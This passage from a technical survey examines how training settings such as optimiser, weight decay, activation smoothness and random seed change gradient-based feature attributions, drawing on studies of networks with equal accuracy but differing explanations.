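$$Y_\alpha(x) = f_\alpha(x), \quad Y_\beta(x) = f_\beta(x), \qquad E_\alpha(x) = A(f_\alpha, x, H), \quad E_\beta(x) = A(f_\beta, x, H)$$

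The treatment effect on the prediction is the difference between $Y_\alpha(x)$ and $Y_\beta(x)$, and the effect on the explanation is the difference between $E_\alpha(x)$ and $E_\beta(x)$. Anyone can observe both effects by running the same image through two networks, whereas a doctor can never observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

Subtraction works well for blood pressure but badly for heatmaps, since subtracting one heatmap from another just gives a third one, with perhaps a thousand positive and negative numbers. Karimi and colleagues therefore use a kernel, a function that returns the similarity of two objects as a single number. A common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

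$$k(a,b) = \exp\!\big(-\gamma \lVert a-b\rVert^2\big)$$

which is 1 for identical heatmaps and approaches 0 as they move apart. Every kernel corresponds to some way $\phi$ of placing objects in an abstract space, and the squared distance in that space serves as the treatment effect:

$$\lVert \phi(a)-\phi(b)\rVert^2 = k(a,a) + k(b,b) - 2k(a,b) = 2 - 2k(a,b)$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$, two heatmaps whose squared Euclidean distance is 1 have a kernel value of $\exp(-0.5) \approx 0.61$, so the effect is $2 - 2\exp(-0.5)$, or about 0.79. The effect rises to 1.73 at a squared distance of 4 and to 1.999 at 16. Moving the heatmaps further apart then hardly changes it, because the maximum is 2. The value of $\gamma$ therefore has to suit the typical distance between heatmaps. If it is much too large, every effect will be close to 2 and the measure can't distinguish a modest change from a drastic one.

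The same formula works for predictions, which in these experiments are lists of ten class scores. Comparing the raw sizes of the two effects would mean little because a prediction has ten numbers and an explanation covers hundreds of pixels. A correlation is more useful because it shows whether the explanation changes most when the prediction does.

### Where the networks came from

Estimating such effects requires a large number of networks. Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) had already trained them for *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, which tested whether a network's accuracy can be predicted from its weights alone. All the networks share a small architecture with three convolutional layers of 16 filters each, followed by a layer that turns the average response of each of the last 16 filters into ten class scores. Each network has 4,970 weights.

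The networks classify images from four datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), small photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR10) and house numbers (SVHN). The last two are normally in colour, but Unterthiner and colleagues converted them to greyscale so that one architecture would fit all four. For each dataset they drew 30,000 random combinations of eight settings and trained one network on each:

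| Setting | Values drawn |
|---|---|
| Optimiser | plain gradient descent, Adam or RMSProp |
| Learning rate | 0.0005 to 0.05 |
| Weight decay ($\ell_2$ penalty) | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-2}$ |
| Dropout rate (share of units switched off at random during training) | 0 to 0.7 |
| Type of initial weights | five standard schemes |
| Variance of initial weights | 0.001 to 0.5 |
| Activation function | ReLU or hyperbolic tangent |
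| Share of the training data | 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% |

The random draws allow a causal interpretation. If engineers had tuned the networks by hand, they might have given the Adam networks lower learning rates than the others, and nobody could tell whether the optimiser or the learning rate had changed the heatmaps. Because the settings were drawn independently, the Adam networks have on average the same mix of other settings as the rest. The learning rate and several other settings are continuous and practically never repeat, so we still can't find two networks that differ only in their optimiser. We have to estimate the effect of one setting by comparing groups of networks.

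Many networks in the collection failed to learn. Unterthiner and colleagues trained every network for 86 epochs whether or not it had learned anything, and on three of the datasets the most common accuracy was around 10%, the same as random guessing with ten classes. Karimi and colleagues therefore divided the networks into eight bands by accuracy, with a separate band for the top 1%. They then explained the networks' predictions with the input gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM.

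### Influence through the prediction and around it

A training setting can affect a heatmap by changing the prediction. If a new optimiser makes the network answer "dog" instead of "cat", an explainer applied to the predicted class will explain the dog score, and the heatmap will change. The setting can also change the heatmap while the network still answers "cat" with the same confidence. Mediation analysis separates these two routes by estimating how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable, here the prediction.

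Karimi and colleagues approximate this by permuting the predictions, so that each explanation is paired with a prediction from a different case. This keeps the overall distribution of predictions but removes the match between each prediction and its own explanation. They count any hyperparameter influence that remains as direct, since it can't depend on the match, and the rest as influence through the prediction.

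They also needed a reference for a perfect result, so they used an "Identity" explanation, which is a copy of the prediction. A training setting can therefore affect Identity only through the prediction.

### Stronger correlation and a wider gap

For the input gradient and Integrated Gradients, the effects of hyperparameters on the prediction and on the explanation correlate more strongly as accuracy rises, but the correlations are modest. The paper's text gives only one value, a maximum of around 0.5, at which one effect accounts for a quarter of the variance in the other. For SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, most of the influence of hyperparameters on the explanation does not pass through the prediction.

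The gap between the explainers and the ideal nevertheless widens in the best networks. This is consistent with the rising correlation because the ideal can rise too. In an invented example, an explainer's score rises from 0.2 to 0.4 between a weak band of networks and a strong one, while the score of Identity, the ideal, rises from 0.3 to 0.8. The explainer follows the prediction more closely in the strong band, but its distance from the ideal grows from 0.1 to 0.4.

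The reference can be expected to rise under permutation. A network that has learned nothing often gives almost the same output for every image, so permuting its predictions changes little, and even a perfect copy of the prediction would show little dependence on it. More accurate networks give more varied predictions, so permuting them changes more.

The result for Grad-CAM is surprising at first, because in this architecture arithmetic ties the heatmap to the prediction. The last layer multiplies the average of each filter's map $A^k$ by a weight $w_k$ and adds a constant $b$. If each map has $Z$ cells, the class score is

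$$S_c = b + \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{k}\sum_{i,j} w_k A^k_{ij}$$

The derivative of $S_c$ with respect to any cell of $A^k$ is $w_k/Z$, so Grad-CAM's heatmap, before the method sets negative values to zero, is $\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}/Z$. These values sum to $S_c - b$ over all cells. Completeness similarly constrains the sum of Integrated Gradients attributions. Individual values can still change while the total stays fixed, so all of a network's evidence for "cat" could shift from the ears to the background without changing the score.

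SmoothGrad is by design less closely tied to the prediction. It uses noisy copies of the image, so it depends on how the network behaves in a neighbourhood around the image, while the prediction depends only on the output for the image itself.

### Should a hyperparameter affect an explanation?

Karimi and colleagues count direct influence as a defect because they think hyperparameters shouldn't inform an explanation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call the premise behind this idea the Model Assumption, which holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. It follows that an explainer is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions. They identify this assumption as a premise behind much of the literature and leave whether it is true to later work.

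The premise can fail for very simple models that agree on only some inputs. Suppose an applicant has an income of 1 and savings of 1, in suitable units. One training setting produces a model that outputs income, $f_\alpha(x) = x_1$, and another produces a model that outputs savings, $f_\beta(x) = x_2$. Both give this applicant a score of 1, so the treatment effect on the prediction is zero. The input gradients are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which have a squared distance of 2, so with $\gamma = 0.5$ the treatment effect on the explanation is $2 - 2\exp(-1)$, or about 1.26.

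All of that effect bypasses the prediction, yet both explanations are correct. If the applicant lost their income, the first model's score would fall to zero and the second model's wouldn't change, so a faithful explainer has to report different features for the two models. Identity would return 1 for both and count as ideal, although its output contains no information about income or savings.

Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced Integrated Gradients, proposed a weaker requirement that avoids this problem. Implementation invariance requires identical attributions only for models that give the same output for *every* possible input, so it doesn't apply to the income and savings models. The input gradient and Integrated Gradients satisfy it because they depend only on the function the network computes, and so does SmoothGrad if the noise is the same. For these three explainers, a training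 setting can change the heatmap only by changing the learned function. Grad-CAM isn't guaranteed to satisfy the requirement, because it uses the values in one internal layer, and two networks can compute the same function through different internal layers.

Training settings do change the function while leaving accuracy alone. In an experiment with ResNet-50 on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) reports that a higher learning rate may leave validation accuracy unaffected while making the gradients smaller and the attributions less sensitive. An input gradient that didn't change along with the network would be wrong. (Equal accuracy is a weaker condition than equal predictions on every image, but even networks that agree on all the available data can have different gradients.)

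Karimi and colleagues' position is more persuasive for someone who only wants to know about a decision, such as a rejected applicant who doesn't care which optimiser the bank used. If two models reject the same person and one explanation recommends a higher income while the other recommends more savings, the advice depends on a technical choice that the applicant never sees. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) raises this problem for models of different types that make the same predictions, where replacing one model with another changes which features a person would need to change, and by how much. Each explanation may describe the bank's model well, but it can't give the applicant a reason that would hold under any equally good model.

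A third position, between these, accepts that explanations vary and holds that the variation should be described. For *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained CamemBERT, a French language model, to tell news articles from opinion pieces, using a different random seed each time. The resulting models had similar accuracy but highlighted different words. Bogaert and colleagues argue that one model's explanation isn't enough in such a case, and that researchers have to check how explanations are distributed across equally good models. If all possible explanations were equally likely, choosing one would be arbitrary. The follow-up, *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026), acknowledges that a distribution of explanations takes readers more effort to interpret than a single one.

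The treatment-effect analysis therefore measures how closely explanations follow predictions, so a low correlation is weak evidence that an explainer is unfaithful. To test faithfulness when a new setting moves the heatmap from the cat's ears to the background, one would have to alter the background and check whether the new network responds to it more than the old one did.

### Limits of the experiment

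The networks are very small and, on the harder datasets, not very accurate. Karimi and colleagues describe their higher-performing models as the ones likely to be deployed, but even the best network for CIFAR10 classifies only 56% of images correctly. Unterthiner and colleagues call their best results on CIFAR10 and SVHN far below the state of the art. The smallest convolutional networks they knew of that exceed 90% on CIFAR10 have about 200 times as many weights and use colour. At least on photographs, the widening gap is therefore a trend among weak classifiers, and it may not continue in more accurate ones.

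Dividing the networks by accuracy also weakens the causal argument. The hyperparameters are independent across the whole collection, but they help determine accuracy, so they may not be independent within a band. For example, plain gradient descent might reach the top 1% only with a high learning rate, while Adam might reach it with a low one. Any difference between the two optimisers within that band could then be partly due to learning rate. The problem is probably worst in the top band, which is the most selective and holds only about 300 networks per dataset.

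Unterthiner and colleagues never trained the same configuration with several seeds. This suited their goal of predicting accuracy, which would have been too easy with near-identical networks in both the training and test data. *Hyper-Representations* (2024) suggests that the single fixed seed may limit the variety of the collection. The results for tabular data showed that changing only the seed can considerably alter how features are ranked. Without repeated seeds, we can't use this collection to tell whether switching the optimiser changes a heatmap more than changing the seed does.

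The permutation also only approximates mediation analysis. A full analysis would change the training setting while keeping each image's prediction at its old value. Permuting the predictions instead creates combinations that a network may never produce, such as a heatmap for a cat paired with a confident prediction of "truck". A more basic difficulty is that the prediction and the heatmap both depend on the network's weights. In all four explainers, the prediction enters the calculation at most through the choice of which class to explain. The two can therefore change together without either influencing the other, so it is hard to say how much of the influence "through the prediction" really passes through it.

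### Larger networks with the prediction held fixed

The nearest later work on larger networks, *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026), uses a different method. Apicella and colleagues trained ResNet-20, an image network with roughly 270,000 weights, on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, and smaller networks on three tabular datasets. They varied the initial weights, the order of the training data and the dropout pattern, first separately and then together. They repeated each of these four setups at four batch sizes on every dataset, training 100 networks each time, for a total of 8,000. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 86%, far above anything in the earlier collection.

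Apicella and colleagues compared attributions only between networks that had similar accuracy and predicted the same class for the same input. This keeps the predicted class fixed without permutation, although the networks' confidence can still differ. They measured how much the networks' top 5% to 25% of features overlapped, using the input gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. Networks with similar accuracy could rank different features highest even when they gave the same answer. On the tabular datasets, changing the initial weights generally produced the lowest overlap of the three sources of randomness. The three differed less on images.

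These results make it harder to dismiss Karimi and colleagues' findings as a peculiarity of tiny, inaccurate networks, since explanations also vary independently of the predicted class in networks that work reasonably well. But Apicella and colleagues varied only batch size among the usual training hyperparameters. They kept the optimiser, learning rate and weight decay fixed for each architecture, so their experiment doesn't test whether those settings affect explanations other than through the prediction, or whether the gap from the ideal keeps growing with accuracy. They also warn that low overlap is not conclusive evidence that two networks work in causally different ways.

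## Weight decay, smoothness, learning rate and other training settings

Suppose a bank tells a rejected applicant that low income was the main reason, and the applicant finds a better-paid job. Meanwhile, the bank retrains its model on newer data, and the new model relies mostly on credit history. The explanation was accurate when given but is no longer useful. In *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023) studied which training settings make this less likely. They derived a bound on how much an input gradient can change when the training data change, then varied several training settings one at a time. By contrast, the 30,000 networks in Karimi and colleagues' study differ in eight settings at once.

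### How a change in the data reaches the gradient

The analysis has two steps. A change in the data moves the network's weights, and the change in the weights moves the input gradient. Let $\theta_1$ be the weights after training on the original data, and $\theta_2$ the weights after further training on the shifted data. The first step is the bound

$$\lVert\theta_2-\theta_1\rVert_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\mathcal L\,d}{\gamma}} + C$$

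Here $d$ is the average distance between old and new examples when they are paired to make that average as small as possible. $\mathcal L$ is the most that the first network's loss can change per unit of change in an input, which should be lower for robust models. $\gamma$ is the strength of weight decay, so training minimises $\ell(\theta) + \gamma\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$, where $\ell$ is the ordinary loss. $C$ depends on the difference between the lowest losses achievable on the two datasets, and is small if those losses are nearly equal.

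The proof assumes that training uses weight decay, that the loss is shaped like a quadratic bowl near its minimum, and that each dataset has only one minimum. Moving the data by $d$ raises the loss of the old weights by at most $\mathcal L d$. Weight decay makes the bowl steep enough that, if the old weights are a distance $r$ from the new minimum, their loss is at least $\gamma r^2$ above the lowest loss on the new data. If the lowest loss is the same on both datasets, then $\gamma r^2 \le \mathcal L d$, which gives the first term of the bound.

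With $\mathcal L d = 0.01$ and a weight decay of $\gamma = 0.001$, the first term is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. If $\mathcal L$ stays the same, raising the weight decay tenfold to 0.01 shrinks the term by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, to 1.

For the second step, Meyer and colleagues define a constant $K$, the average sensitivity of the input gradient to small changes in the weights. They take the average over the data and over all the weights on the straight line from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$. Then

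$$\mathbb E_x\lVert\nabla_x f(x;\theta_2)-\nabla_x f(x;\theta_1)\rVert_2 \;\le\; K\,\lVert\theta_2-\theta_1\rVert_2$$

$K$ is hard to calculate for a deep network. For a network with one hidden layer and normally distributed inputs, they show that $K$ is at most the average of $\lVert\theta\rVert_2 + \beta\,\phi(\theta)$. The path norm $\phi(\theta)$ is the square root of the sum of $(W_2W_1)^2$ over all paths from an input through a hidden unit to the output, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the two weights on the path. The constant $\beta$ is an upper bound on the curvature of the activation function, the nonlinear function that each hidden unit applies to its input. The argument therefore relies on weight decay both to keep the two minima close together and to keep the weights small.

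The one-minimum assumption is false for ordinary neural networks. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function the network computes, so the weights can change a lot while every input gradient stays the same. For this reason, Meyer and colleagues describe their conditions as sufficient but not necessary for stability, and they use the bound to predict only the direction of an effect, not its size.

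### Smooth activations and small weights

ReLU has a slope of 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, so a unit's contribution to the input gradient switches on or off abruptly. Softplus is a smooth alternative:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\!\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big)$$

With $\beta = 5$, the slope of softplus rises from 0.12 to 0.88 as $z$ goes from −0.4 to 0.4. With $\beta = 10$, the same rise happens between −0.2 and 0.2, and softplus approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows. The curvature of softplus never exceeds $\beta/4$, but ReLU's curvature at zero has no finite bound, so the one-layer result doesn't cover ReLU networks.

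Curvature and weight size also control how much the gradient changes when the *input* changes, which is the kind of stability that *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) analyses. For a single softplus unit with weights $w$, the gradient is the slope multiplied by $w$, and moving the input by $\delta$ changes the gradient by at most $\tfrac{\beta}{4}\lVert w\rVert^2\lVert\delta\rVert$. Halving the weights cuts this limit to a quarter, but it also makes the gradient smaller, so not all of the reduction is a gain in stability.

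A short calculation separates the two effects. For any positive $c$,

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(cz) = c\;\mathrm{softplus}_{c\beta}(z), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\;\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$$

Halving a softplus unit's incoming weights therefore halves its output and smooths it as much as halving $\beta$ would. Shrinking a ReLU unit's weights does not smooth it. In a ReLU network without bias terms, shrinking all the weights by the same proportion scales every input gradient by the same factor, so the ranking of the features doesn't change. Weight decay can still change the ranking in such a network, but only by leading training to a different function.

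### Experiments on three tables

Meyer and colleagues tested these ideas on three tabular datasets. The WHO data have 2,928 rows and 18 features, and the task is to predict whether a country's life expectancy is above the global median. HELOC has 9,871 loan applicants and 23 features. Their version of Adult Income has 32,561 people and six features. For WHO, they trained the original model on data from before 2012 and the new one on data from all years. For the other two, they simulated a shift by adding random noise to the training data, then compared each original model with ten models trained on different noisy copies.

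All the networks had five layers of 50 units, and every result is an average over ten trials. In the fine-tuning experiments, the second network started from the first one's final weights. In the retraining experiments it started from scratch, although with the same random initial weights as the first. These are the retraining results on WHO:

| Network | Weight decay | Gradient change | Signed top-feature agreement | Test accuracy before the shift |
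|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0.295 | 0.63 | 93.3% |
| ReLU | 0.001 | 0.150 | 0.64 | 93.9% |
| ReLU | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.73 | 93.4% |
| Softplus, $\beta=10$ | 0.001 | 0.102 | 0.72 | 92.9% |
| Softplus, $\beta=5$ | 0.001 | 0.076 | 0.77 | 91.5% |

Gradient change is the average Euclidean distance between the two networks' input gradients. The agreement column gives top-k agreement, counting only features with the same sign in both networks. The appendix doesn't give k, but the scores match the paper's top-three results much better than its top-five results.

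Both measures move in the direction the theory predicts. The effect of fine-tuning is less clear. In ReLU networks with a weight decay of 0.001, fine-tuning from the old weights changed the weights much less than retraining did (1.53 versus 3.50), but it changed the explanations only slightly less (a gradient change of 0.122 versus 0.150).

### Smaller gradients or steadier rankings?

The fiftyfold drop in gradient change, from 0.150 to 0.003, could reflect shorter gradients rather than more stable explanations, because Euclidean distance shrinks with the gradients. For example, two networks with gradients $(0.3, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 0.3)$ rank the two features in opposite order, and the distance between the gradients is 0.28. Dividing both gradients by 50 reduces the distance to less than 0.006, but the rankings are still opposite.

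The same increase in weight decay had a smaller effect on the agreement scores, which don't depend on scale, raising them from 0.64 to 0.73. The earlier increase, from 0 to 0.001, halved the gradient change but barely changed agreement. Softplus with $\beta = 5$ produced the highest agreement in the table, although it only halved the gradient change relative to ReLU. The strongest weight decay produced the smallest gradient change, so the best setting depends on which measure is used.

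Most of the fiftyfold drop therefore probably comes from the gradients getting smaller. Small reductions in the weights compound because the input gradient contains a product of weights from every layer. In a ReLU network with five layers of weights and no biases, halving all the weights would divide the gradient of the raw output score by 32. Dividing each distance by the typical length of the gradients would show how much of the drop remains after accounting for this shrinkage.

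Agreement of 0.73 is still far above the 0.17 (3/18) expected by chance for top-three lists, and requiring signs to match lowers the chance level further. The same increase in weight decay also raised agreement from 0.59 to 0.70 for LIME and from 0.56 to 0.67 for Kernel SHAP. Weight decay therefore seems to make the ranking more stable on these data, though by much less than one would expect from the gradient distances.

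Weight decay may also affect which features a network uses. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) studies methods that train networks to ignore features marked as irrelevant. On DecoyDERM, a dataset with misleading features, weight decay and the strength of the penalty for using irrelevant features were among the settings that mattered most for how well these methods worked. A bank that increases weight decay to get steadier explanations may therefore also change the reasons for its decisions.

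The choice of explainer made a larger difference than the choice of training setting. For ReLU networks with a weight decay of 0.001, signed agreement between top-five lists was as follows:

| Explainer | WHO, 18 features | HELOC, 23 features | Adult, 6 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
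| *Random lists, ignoring signs* | *0.28* | *0.22* | *0.83* |

The top-five scores in the Adult column are very weak evidence that the networks rank the same features highest. A top-five list from six features leaves out only one, so two lists always share at least four features, and random lists overlap by 0.83 on average. Random signs would halve that figure, so a score of 0.84 is evidence that the signs mostly agree. The top-three scores, which range from 0.87 to 0.98, are more informative because random lists would overlap by only 0.5 on average, before accounting for signs.

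Even on the larger tables, the scores are discouraging for someone who receives five reasons. The input gradient gave the same five features with the same signs in only 3% of cases on WHO and 1% on HELOC, while SmoothGrad did so in 90% on both. Meyer and colleagues suggest that SmoothGrad is steadier because of its averaging. With enough noise, SmoothGrad describes the network's general trend more than its behaviour for one applicant, and the general trend is likely to change less with retraining. Some of the variation in LIME's scores comes from LIME itself, which Meyer and colleagues attribute mostly to its number of samples.

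They also tested tree models on HELOC, where the theory doesn't apply, with mixed results. Shallower decision trees gave steadier explanations when the added noise was small, but not always when it was large. For boosted trees, stronger regularisation made SHAP explanations steadier, while LIME showed no clear pattern.

### Learning rate, batch size and epochs

The remaining settings don't appear in the bound. Meyer and colleagues varied them one at a time on HELOC, starting from a learning rate of 0.2, batches of 128 examples and 30 epochs. After each epoch of retraining, they compared the new network's explanations with those of the original network.

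Higher learning rates made the gradients less stable, and faster learning rate decay made them more stable. Smaller batches and longer training of the original network both reduced stability. The retrained network resembled the original most after about 20 epochs of retraining, whether the original had trained for 20 epochs or 60. In the 60-epoch case, retraining beyond that point made the two networks less similar.

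Their explanation is that the two networks follow different paths because their data differ, and that larger steps, or more of them, take the networks further apart. The experiment doesn't distinguish between several versions of this idea. For instance, halving the batch size doubles the number of updates in an epoch and makes each update noisier, and either change could be responsible.

Because both networks start from the same initial weights, a learning rate of zero would give identical explanations even though neither network had learned anything. Some of the stability from low learning rates and short training may therefore come from a lack of training. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge this problem for learning-rate decay, where a strong setting stopped training after around 20 epochs. A fair comparison would train every network to the same accuracy.

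These findings and the earlier Imagenette result, in which a higher learning rate made attributions *less* sensitive, can both hold because the experiments tested different changes. The Imagenette experiment changed the image slightly and kept the network fixed, whereas Meyer and colleagues changed the network. A high learning rate may produce a smoother function, whose gradient barely changes between similar images, but each retraining may produce a different smooth function.

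### Smoothness in image networks

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, studied whether softplus makes the gradient heatmaps of image networks less grainy. They measured graininess by expected frequency, the average frequency of a heatmap's patterns weighted by their power, which is higher for fine speckle than for broad patches. They also defined an explanation gap, the difference in expected frequency between an explainer's heatmap and the plain input gradient.

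On Imagenette, with a small convolutional network, they found (values multiplied by 10,000):

| Explainer | ReLU: frequency | ReLU: gap | Softplus, $\beta=0.9$: frequency | Softplus, $\beta=0.9$: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

Training with softplus roughly halved the graininess of the input gradient, a bigger reduction than SmoothGrad achieved on the ReLU network. It also left little graininess for SmoothGrad to remove. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that training a smoother network is better than smoothing the explanation afterwards, because an explainer that hides fine detail misrepresents a network that relies on that detail.

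That argument is reasonable, but the zeros in the table don't support it. The gap compares each heatmap with the input gradient, so the input gradient has a gap of zero on every network by definition. A small gap is also weak evidence that other explainers are faithful, because the measure ignores position. Moving a heatmap from a dog to the wall behind it would leave the gap unchanged.

Because ReLU networks learn faster, Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training each network once it reached a fixed validation accuracy, which was only 60% on Imagenette. When they removed this cap and trained for about 200 epochs, the smoother networks ended up less accurate and the trend in graininess was less clear. Softplus networks were also slightly less accurate on the WHO data.

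The learning rate changed the shape of the frequency curve but not the overall pattern at high frequencies, and network depth had little effect. Adding random noise to the training images made almost no difference. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network using the statistics of each batch, made the gradients considerably grainier.

The benefit of smooth activations may not extend to transformers, the architecture behind most current language models and many image models. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained a vision transformer on Imagenette once with ReLU and once with GELU, a smooth activation common in such models. The input gradient was slightly grainier with GELU (0.248 versus 0.239). They suggest that their theory, which uses an approximation for simpler networks, may not describe transformers. None of these experiments measured whether heatmaps stay the same after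 retraining, so the evidence that softplus helps with that comes from the three tables.

Data augmentation, which alters training examples to add variety, can also change attributions. *Analyzing Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation on Model Interpretability* (2023) examines methods that combine two images. Mixup blends them, for example 70% cat and 30% dog, and blends the labels in the same proportion. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto the other. Networks trained this way tended to be more accurate, but their heatmaps matched the location of the labelled object less well on average. The heatmaps may still be faithful, because a network that has to recognise a cat from whatever part CutMix leaves visible may well learn to use other parts of the image.

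### The choice of optimiser

The clearest evidence on optimisers comes from linear models, whose coefficients are the input gradient of the score, so no separate explainer is needed. Crawford, Chikina and Greene (2024), in *Optimizer's dilemma*, used the activity of 16,148 genes to predict whether a tumour carries a mutation in each of 84 cancer-related genes. They used logistic regression with a LASSO penalty, which pushes many coefficients to exactly zero. They fitted the models with coordinate descent, which adjusts one coefficient at a time, and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes small steps based on a few examples at a time.

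Performance was similar overall, with SGD ahead for 58 genes and coordinate descent for 25, but the explanations differed. The best coordinate-descent models generally used fewer than 2,500 genes, whereas the best SGD models mostly used many more. A biologist who read the nonzero coefficients as a list of relevant genes would get a short list from coordinate descent and often a very long one from SGD.

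Part of this difference comes from the strength of the penalty, which Crawford and colleagues tuned separately for each optimiser. The optimiser itself also mattered. The loss has no false minima, so both methods should reach equally good solutions if they run for long enough. With a weak penalty, however, coordinate descent fitted the training data almost perfectly, while SGD with a tuned learning rate did not. SGD had apparently stopped short of the minimum, at a point that depended on the learning rate. Crawford and colleagues compared the number of genes in the models but left open whether the two optimisers emphasise the same biological pathways.

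In *A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection*, Subasi, Cree and colleagues (2024) varied the optimiser and batch size used to train a small neural network that detects cyberattacks from 77 features of network traffic. Replacing the RMSprop optimiser with Adam, which also adapts the step size for each weight, changed which features ranked highest by SHAP. Increasing the batch size from 256 to 512 did too. Standard performance measures such as accuracy changed by no more than 0.1%.

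The evidence for both halves of that conclusion is weaker than it looks. On the same dataset, the top features also differed substantially between runs that changed only the random seed, so the switch to Adam may not have caused the new ranking. Thirty of the 77 features have a correlation of at least 0.95 with another feature, and a network can shift its reliance between such near-duplicates with little effect on performance. As for performance, 99.4% of the records are attacks, and the original network misclassified only about 0.02% of cases, so a change of 0.1 percentage points would be five times its error rate. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is better suited to such imbalanced data, changed by up to 2%.

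A better test would start both optimisers from the same initial weights. *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning* (2026) does this for a different kind of explanation. Its networks were trained to label individual examples using only counts for groups of examples, so many different labellings fitted the data. In all 28 pairs where the SGD and Adam networks both matched every count, the two networks learned different labellings. This result concerns labels rather than feature scores, but it makes it plausible that changing only the optimiser can change which of several equally good solutions a network learns, and therefore which features an accurate explainer would report.

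## Why equally accurate models can give different explanations

Accuracy is the share of cases that a model labels correctly. An attribution depends on how the model's score would change if the input changed. Two models' attributions can therefore differ even if the models assign the same label to every possible input. For some explainers, the attributions can differ even if the models' probabilities match too.

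### Labels fix only the sign of the score

A two-class classifier typically computes a score $h(x)$ and predicts the class from its sign, for example positive for "will repay" and negative for "will default". Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) prove in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* that the labels put almost no constraint on the gradient of the score. For any bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable function $g$, even one unrelated to $h$, and any small distance $\epsilon$, there is a second classifier that gives every input the same label as the first, but whose input gradient equals $\nabla g$ everywhere except within $\epsilon/2$ of the decision boundary (the points where the label changes).

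The proof constructs the second classifier by shifting $g$ up or down. For a small constant $c > 0$, its score is

$$\hat h(x) = \begin{cases} g(x) - \inf g + c & \text{where the label is positive} \\ g(x) - \sup g - c & \text{where the label is negative} \end{cases}$$

The first line is never below $c$ and the second is never above $-c$, so the labels match. Adding a constant doesn't change a gradient, so both lines have the same gradient as $g$. To keep the score from jumping at the boundary, Black and colleagues multiply it by $2d(x)/\epsilon$ at points within $\epsilon/2$ of the boundary, where $d(x)$ is the distance to the boundary. The score then goes smoothly to zero at the boundary without changing sign.

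For example, suppose a bank accepts applicants whose income is above a cutoff and ignores their savings. Let $x_1$ be income minus the cutoff and $x_2$ be savings relative to the average. A simple score for this rule is $h(x) = x_1$, with gradient $(1, 0)$. Now let $g(x) = \tanh(x_2)$, which lies between −1 and 1, and $c = 0.1$. The new score is $\tanh(x_2) + 1.1$ for accepted applicants and $\tanh(x_2) - 1.1$ for rejected ones. The decisions are unchanged, but away from the cutoff the input gradient attributes the score entirely to savings, which never affect a decision.

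Integrated Gradients can avoid this error if its path crosses the boundary. With a baseline of $(-1, 0)$ and an applicant at $(1, 0)$, it attributes the whole rise of 2.2 to income. But if the baseline is another accepted applicant, the path stays on one side of the boundary and income again receives a score of zero.

The theorem shows that such classifiers exist, but not that training would produce one. Training usually minimises a loss that depends on the size of the score as well as its sign, and it may rarely produce a score that changes steeply at the boundary and has unrelated slopes elsewhere. Experiments are needed to determine how much the gradients of real refits differ.

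### The same probabilities from different logits

Requiring two models to match in their probabilities rather than just their labels would rule out the savings example, but not every difference in gradients. A network with several classes computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits $f_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}}$$

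Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit changes each logit's gradient by $\nabla g(x)$, which can be anything. The probabilities, the loss and the gradient of the loss stay the same, because the factor $e^{g(x)}$ cancels from the numerator and denominator of the softmax. Many explainers use logits, so they can give different explanations for models that make identical predictions.

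Suppose a network has logits $f_{\text{cat}} = x_1$ and $f_{\text{dog}} = 0$, where $x_1$ measures how pointed the ears are and $x_2$ measures how bright the background is. Adding $5x_2$ to both logits leaves the probability of "cat" at $1/(1+e^{-x_1})$ for every image. But the gradient of the cat logit changes from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 5)$, so the background appears five times as important as the ears. The different gradients don't violate implementation invariance, because the two networks compute different logits even though their probabilities are identical.

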